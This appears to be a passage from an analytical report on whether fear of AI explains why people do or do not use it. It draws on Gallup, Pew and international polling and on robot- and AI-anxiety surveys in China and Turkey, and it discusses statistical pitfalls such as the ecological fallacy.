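Gallup, another American polling organisation, asks employees how often they use AI at work. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, 53 percent of American employees said in August 2026 that they used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year. The table shows the percentages for the six quarters up to then. The earlier figures come from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, and from Gallup.

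| Quarter | At least a few times a year | At least a few times a week | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, 2025 | 40 | 19 | 8 |
| Third, 2025 | 45 | 23 | 10 |
| Fourth, 2025 | 46 | 26 | 12 |
| First, 2026 | 50 | 28 | 13 |
| Second, 2026 | 52 | 30 | 15 |
| Third, 2026 | 53 | 32 | 16 |

In the last two quarters, the share of people who use AI at all grew by three points, while the share who use it every week grew by four. Part of the growth in weekly use therefore comes from people who had already tried AI and now use it more.

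Estimates of AI use at work vary between pollsters. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) puts daily use for work at 23 percent in November 2025, nearly twice Gallup's figure for the same quarter. The NORC poll had about 1,100 respondents, compared with more than 20,000 in Gallup's surveys, and the questions differed. Both pollsters found use rising quickly.

These figures measure behaviour and are weak evidence of how people feel while using AI. Kemp (2026) reports in Gallup's newest article on the subject, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, that frequent users spend less time searching and writing than before, but that most notice no change in mental effort.

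### Worry and use in the United States

If fear governed acceptance, people would use AI less where they became more nervous about it. The United States has the best data for a rough check. The table combines Pew's figures on concern with its figures on ChatGPT use, which come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

| Percentage of American adults | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
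|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Use ChatGPT | 18 | 23 | 34 | 44 |

The share of adults using ChatGPT more than doubled while concern stayed the same. In 2026 Pew changed its question from whether people had ever used ChatGPT to whether they use it, so that year's figure is only roughly comparable with earlier ones. Use at work also grew. Gallup's first figure, from 2023, was 21 percent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and the figure is now 53 percent. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll from March, likewise found Americans using AI more while their views of it got worse.

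Many people who use chatbots must also worry about AI. In Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 49 percent used chatbots and 71 percent thought that AI would make their personal information less secure. Even if all the non-users shared this worry, they would make up only 51 percent of adults, so at least 20 percent must have been worried users. At least four in ten chatbot users therefore expected AI to make their information less secure. By the same reasoning, at least a quarter of users thought AI was advancing too quickly.

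The mismatch is clearer when the figures are broken down by age. The figures for chatbot use, from *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), date from February 2026, and those for concern date from June.

| Age | Use chatbots | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 59% |

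Adults under 30 use chatbots the most, and they are more concerned about AI than people aged 50 to 64, who use chatbots much less. Concern has also grown the most among adults under 30, from 31 percent in 2021 to 55 percent in 2026. In February, 48 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37 percent of people aged 50 and over. Quinnipiac University found that Generation Z was the most pessimistic about jobs. Young people looking for a first job have equally good reason to worry about employers replacing beginners with AI and to learn to use it.

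Among people over 65, the pattern seems to fit a fear explanation better, because their concern is high and their chatbot use is low. But those who are retired have less reason to use chatbots, and Gottfried and colleagues note that older people are often slower to take up new technology in general.

These findings don't rule out an effect of fear on use, because concern about AI in daily life is different from fear of interacting with it. If Americans became less nervous about chatbots as they got used to them but stayed just as worried about society, use would rise while concern stayed flat, which is what happened. In the experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, a first conversation with a chatbot made people less afraid of it but didn't change their hopes for what AI could do for society, which makes this explanation plausible.

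Falling fear might explain part of the increase in use, which would support one version of the fifth premise. It would also weaken another version, because it could not explain why half of the population remains more concerned than excited. That reluctance would have persisted while the fear went away.

Between 2023 and 2026, AI systems also became far more capable, and more employers provided them. If these changes increased use more than fear reduced it, even a strong effect of fear could fail to show up in national figures. The American trend still rules out the idea that a worried public won't use AI.

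### Comparing countries

In the 2026 Ipsos wave, 62 percent of British respondents said that AI products made them nervous, 12 points above the average, and only 29 percent were excited. Americans are also more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked about it, according to Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*.

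A lack of nervousness about AI isn't enough to make people use it. In the 2023 Ipsos survey, only about a quarter of Japanese respondents said that AI products made them nervous, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with more than six in ten Americans. Yet a 2024 Japanese government white paper reported that about 9 percent of people in Japan had used generative AI, versus 46 percent in the United States.

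As with NARS scores, translation and answering habits may account for some of the difference in nervousness between countries. A 40-point gap is probably too large to be due entirely to wording, but a five-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

Even with perfect translations, a pattern between countries need not hold between individuals. Here are two invented countries, each with 100 people:

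| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Nervous people | 60 | 30 |
| Nervous people who use AI | 30 (50%) | 6 (20%) |
| Calm people | 40 | 70 |
| Calm people who use AI | 32 (80%) | 35 (50%) |
| All who use AI | 62 | 41 |

National totals can hide a link between nervousness about AI and lower use of it. For example, country A could have twice as many nervous people as country B and more people who use AI, even though nervous people in each country are 30 percentage points less likely to use AI than calm people. This could happen if both groups use AI more in country A, perhaps because employers there provide it or because it works better in the local language. A pollster who saw only the totals might conclude that nervousness encourages use, or at least does not reduce it.

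Inferring something about individuals from group averages in this way is called the ecological fallacy. People can make the same mistake when comparing Japan with the United States, or one country in two different years. If country B were the United States in 2023 and country A the United States in 2026, nervousness and use would both have risen, even though nervous people were less likely to use AI in each year.

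The example can also be used to estimate how much fear reduces AI use. If the 60 nervous people in country A used AI at the same rate as the calm people, 48 of them would use it instead of 30, raising the total from 62 to 80. Fear would then account for 18 of the country's 38 non-users, assuming that nervousness itself causes the difference. To do this calculation for a real country, a pollster would have to ask the same people about both their use of AI and their unease in dealing with it, and publish the two answers together.

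### Fear scales and the general public

A few researchers have given the NARS or an AI anxiety scale to broader groups than students. They usually recruit whoever is willing to answer, so their surveys can't measure how common fear is in a country. The surveys are more useful for finding out who tends to be afraid.

#### Healthcare robots in China

For *Heterogeneity of Attitudes toward Robots in Healthcare among the Chinese Public*, Bi, Gao and colleagues surveyed 428 people between March and June 2022, mostly by sharing a poster on the messaging app WeChat. The participants were 18 to 74 years old, and about three quarters had no experience with healthcare robots. The researchers used latent profile analysis, which sorts people by similar patterns of answers, and found three groups. The scores are averages per statement, from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more negative attitudes.

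| Group | Share | Pattern of NARS scores |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 37% | Below 2.3 on every statement |
| Neutral | 47% | Between 2.0 and 3.3 |
| Ambivalent | 16% | Above 3.5 on interaction and social influence, but 2.3 to 2.5 on emotion |

Only the ambivalent group, about one in six people, reported clear unease about dealing with healthcare robots. Yet this group was fairly positive about robots with emotions. Bi and colleagues suggest that these people would like robots to be warm companions but doubt whether robots are competent enough.

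The ambivalent group may instead consist largely of people who tend to agree with whatever they read. Someone who rates every statement 3.6 scores 3.6 on the 11 negative statements and 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 on the three reverse-scored statements about emotion, which is almost exactly the ambivalent pattern. The survey data aren't enough to distinguish people who answer this way from people with truly mixed feelings.

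The ambivalent group's level of schooling fits this explanation, since survey researchers have often found that less educated people are more inclined to agree with statements. People who had left school after junior high or earlier had about 31 times the odds of being ambivalent rather than optimistic, compared with the most educated participants. The 95 percent interval runs from 8 to 129, so the effect is clearly large, but its size is very uncertain. Less educated people may also really be more uneasy about robots. Adding a few favourable statements about interaction would help to separate the two explanations.

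The odds of being ambivalent were about one sixth as high for people under 45 as for people aged 60 and over. They were about one fifth as high for people who had used a wearable device, such as a fitness band, as for those who hadn't. But people with computer experience were more likely to be neutral than optimistic, which doesn't fit the idea that familiarity always improves attitudes. Gender was not among the characteristics that differed between the groups.

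Bi and colleagues also conclude that all the respondents had negative attitudes toward the social influence of healthcare robots, but their own figures contradict this. The optimistic group, more than a third of the sample, averaged less than 2.3 on every statement, below the midpoint of 3, so it disagreed with the worries about society too. All three groups were, however, more negative about social influence than about interaction, as Nomura's students in Japan had been.

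#### AI anxiety in Turkey

*The social anatomy of AI anxiety* reports a survey of 1,151 adults in Turkey, conducted between July and October 2024. Uğur and Dursun used both online and paper questionnaires, and the paper ones helped them reach people who rarely go online. They measured nine things separately, including discomfort in interacting directly with AI, worry about jobs, and "technoparanoia", which is anxiety about surveillance, control and misuse.

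Men and women differed in their anxiety about interaction by about a fifth of a standard deviation. With a gap this small, a randomly chosen person from the more anxious gender would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the other about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no gap. Age groups, which ranged from 18 to over 55, did not differ significantly on any of the nine scales.

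People who used AI were more anxious about it in general than people who didn't, and scored higher on technoparanoia. If anxiety kept people away from AI, non-users should have been more anxious. Using AI may give people more to worry about, or people who follow the subject closely may both use AI and worry about it. The abstract doesn't list interaction anxiety among the scales on which users scored higher. If fear of interaction explains why non-users stay away, it should be the easiest of these anxieties to find among them.

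Uğur and Dursun also found that the strongest predictors of general anxiety about AI were technoparanoia and the sense that society overlooks AI's risks, while people who were confident with technology were less anxious. This fits the view that AI anxiety is mostly about society, but they did not include interaction anxiety among the predictors, so their analysis couldn't have shown it to be a stronger one.

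In the Chinese survey, older people were more likely to be uneasy about healthcare robots, but in the Turkish survey, age made no clear difference to anxiety about AI. The Chinese respondents may have been picturing a machine that lifts or washes patients, which a 70-year-old can imagine needing sooner than a student can. The timing may also matter, since the Turkish survey took place two years later, after chatbots had spread. Neither sample was random, so the difference might just reflect which older people answered.

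### The reasons people give

In February 2026, Pew gave Americans who never use chatbots five possible reasons for not using them and asked whether each was a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Major or minor |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 83% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 79% |
| Don't trust chatbots to be accurate | 45% | 76% |
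| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 55% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 14% |

The survey's list of reasons did not include discomfort in dealing with a chatbot, so the survey can't show how common that discomfort is. The closest option was fear of being judged, which hardly anyone called a major reason. But that is fear of other people's opinions, and someone without it can still dislike the way a chatbot talks to them.

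Some unease may be hidden in the other answers. People who would rather not admit to being nervous can easily say they are "not interested", and people who don't know how to use a chatbot may be afraid of looking foolish. The brother in the earlier example might well choose both answers. But the two reasons about privacy and accuracy are specific complaints about the product, and non-users who merely wanted a polite excuse had no need to choose them. The average non-user gave about two major reasons.

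Two thirds of non-users said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and only 5 percent thought it very or extremely likely. If lack of interest is the main obstacle, a course that makes chatbots less frightening won't persuade many of them to start, but a good reason to use one might.

Gallup asked a similar question of employees who have AI tools at work but don't use them. Fortune (2026) reports that 46 percent preferred to keep working as they do now. About four in ten said they were ethically opposed to AI, worried about data privacy or didn't believe AI would help them, according to NDTV. Jones (2026), in *Why your employees aren’t using AI*, adds that employees mentioned fear of being replaced and feeling unprepared.

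Feeling unprepared is the closest of these to fear of interaction, and an employer can address it. Fear of being replaced is different, because an employee who expects the company to cut jobs once the software works has a reason to avoid it even if it is comfortable to use. The preference for current methods is the hardest to interpret because it may come from habit, unease, or a sensible judgement that the old way is faster.

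Experience can also put people off AI. One lawyer in the same news reports had tried it for legal research and found that it made up information, even when she used tools designed for legal work. She also worried that judges would penalise lawyers who filed false citations.

Many employees who don't use AI have had little opportunity to do so. In August 2026, 49 percent of American employees said their organisation had introduced AI, and 26 percent said it had communicated a clear plan for using it. In organisations with AI, employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported its use were 1.7 times as likely to use it every week. Managers may give more support to teams that already like AI, so support may not cause all of this difference. Gallup advises managers to explain where AI is useful and to address practical and ethical concerns, which is reasonable given the reasons that non-users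 chose.

The surveys allow a rough upper limit on how far fear could explain why people don't use chatbots. In the Chinese twin study, about one person in seven scored above the midpoint for personal unease about robots, and the ambivalent group in the healthcare survey was about as large. In the United States, 51 in every 100 adults don't use chatbots. If one in seven American adults, or about 14 in 100, felt the same unease about chatbots and avoided them for that reason alone, fear would still explain only a little over a quarter of non-use, and these assumptions are generous. Nobody has measured the share of American adults who feel this way, but it would have to be about 26 in 100 for fear to explain most of the non-use.
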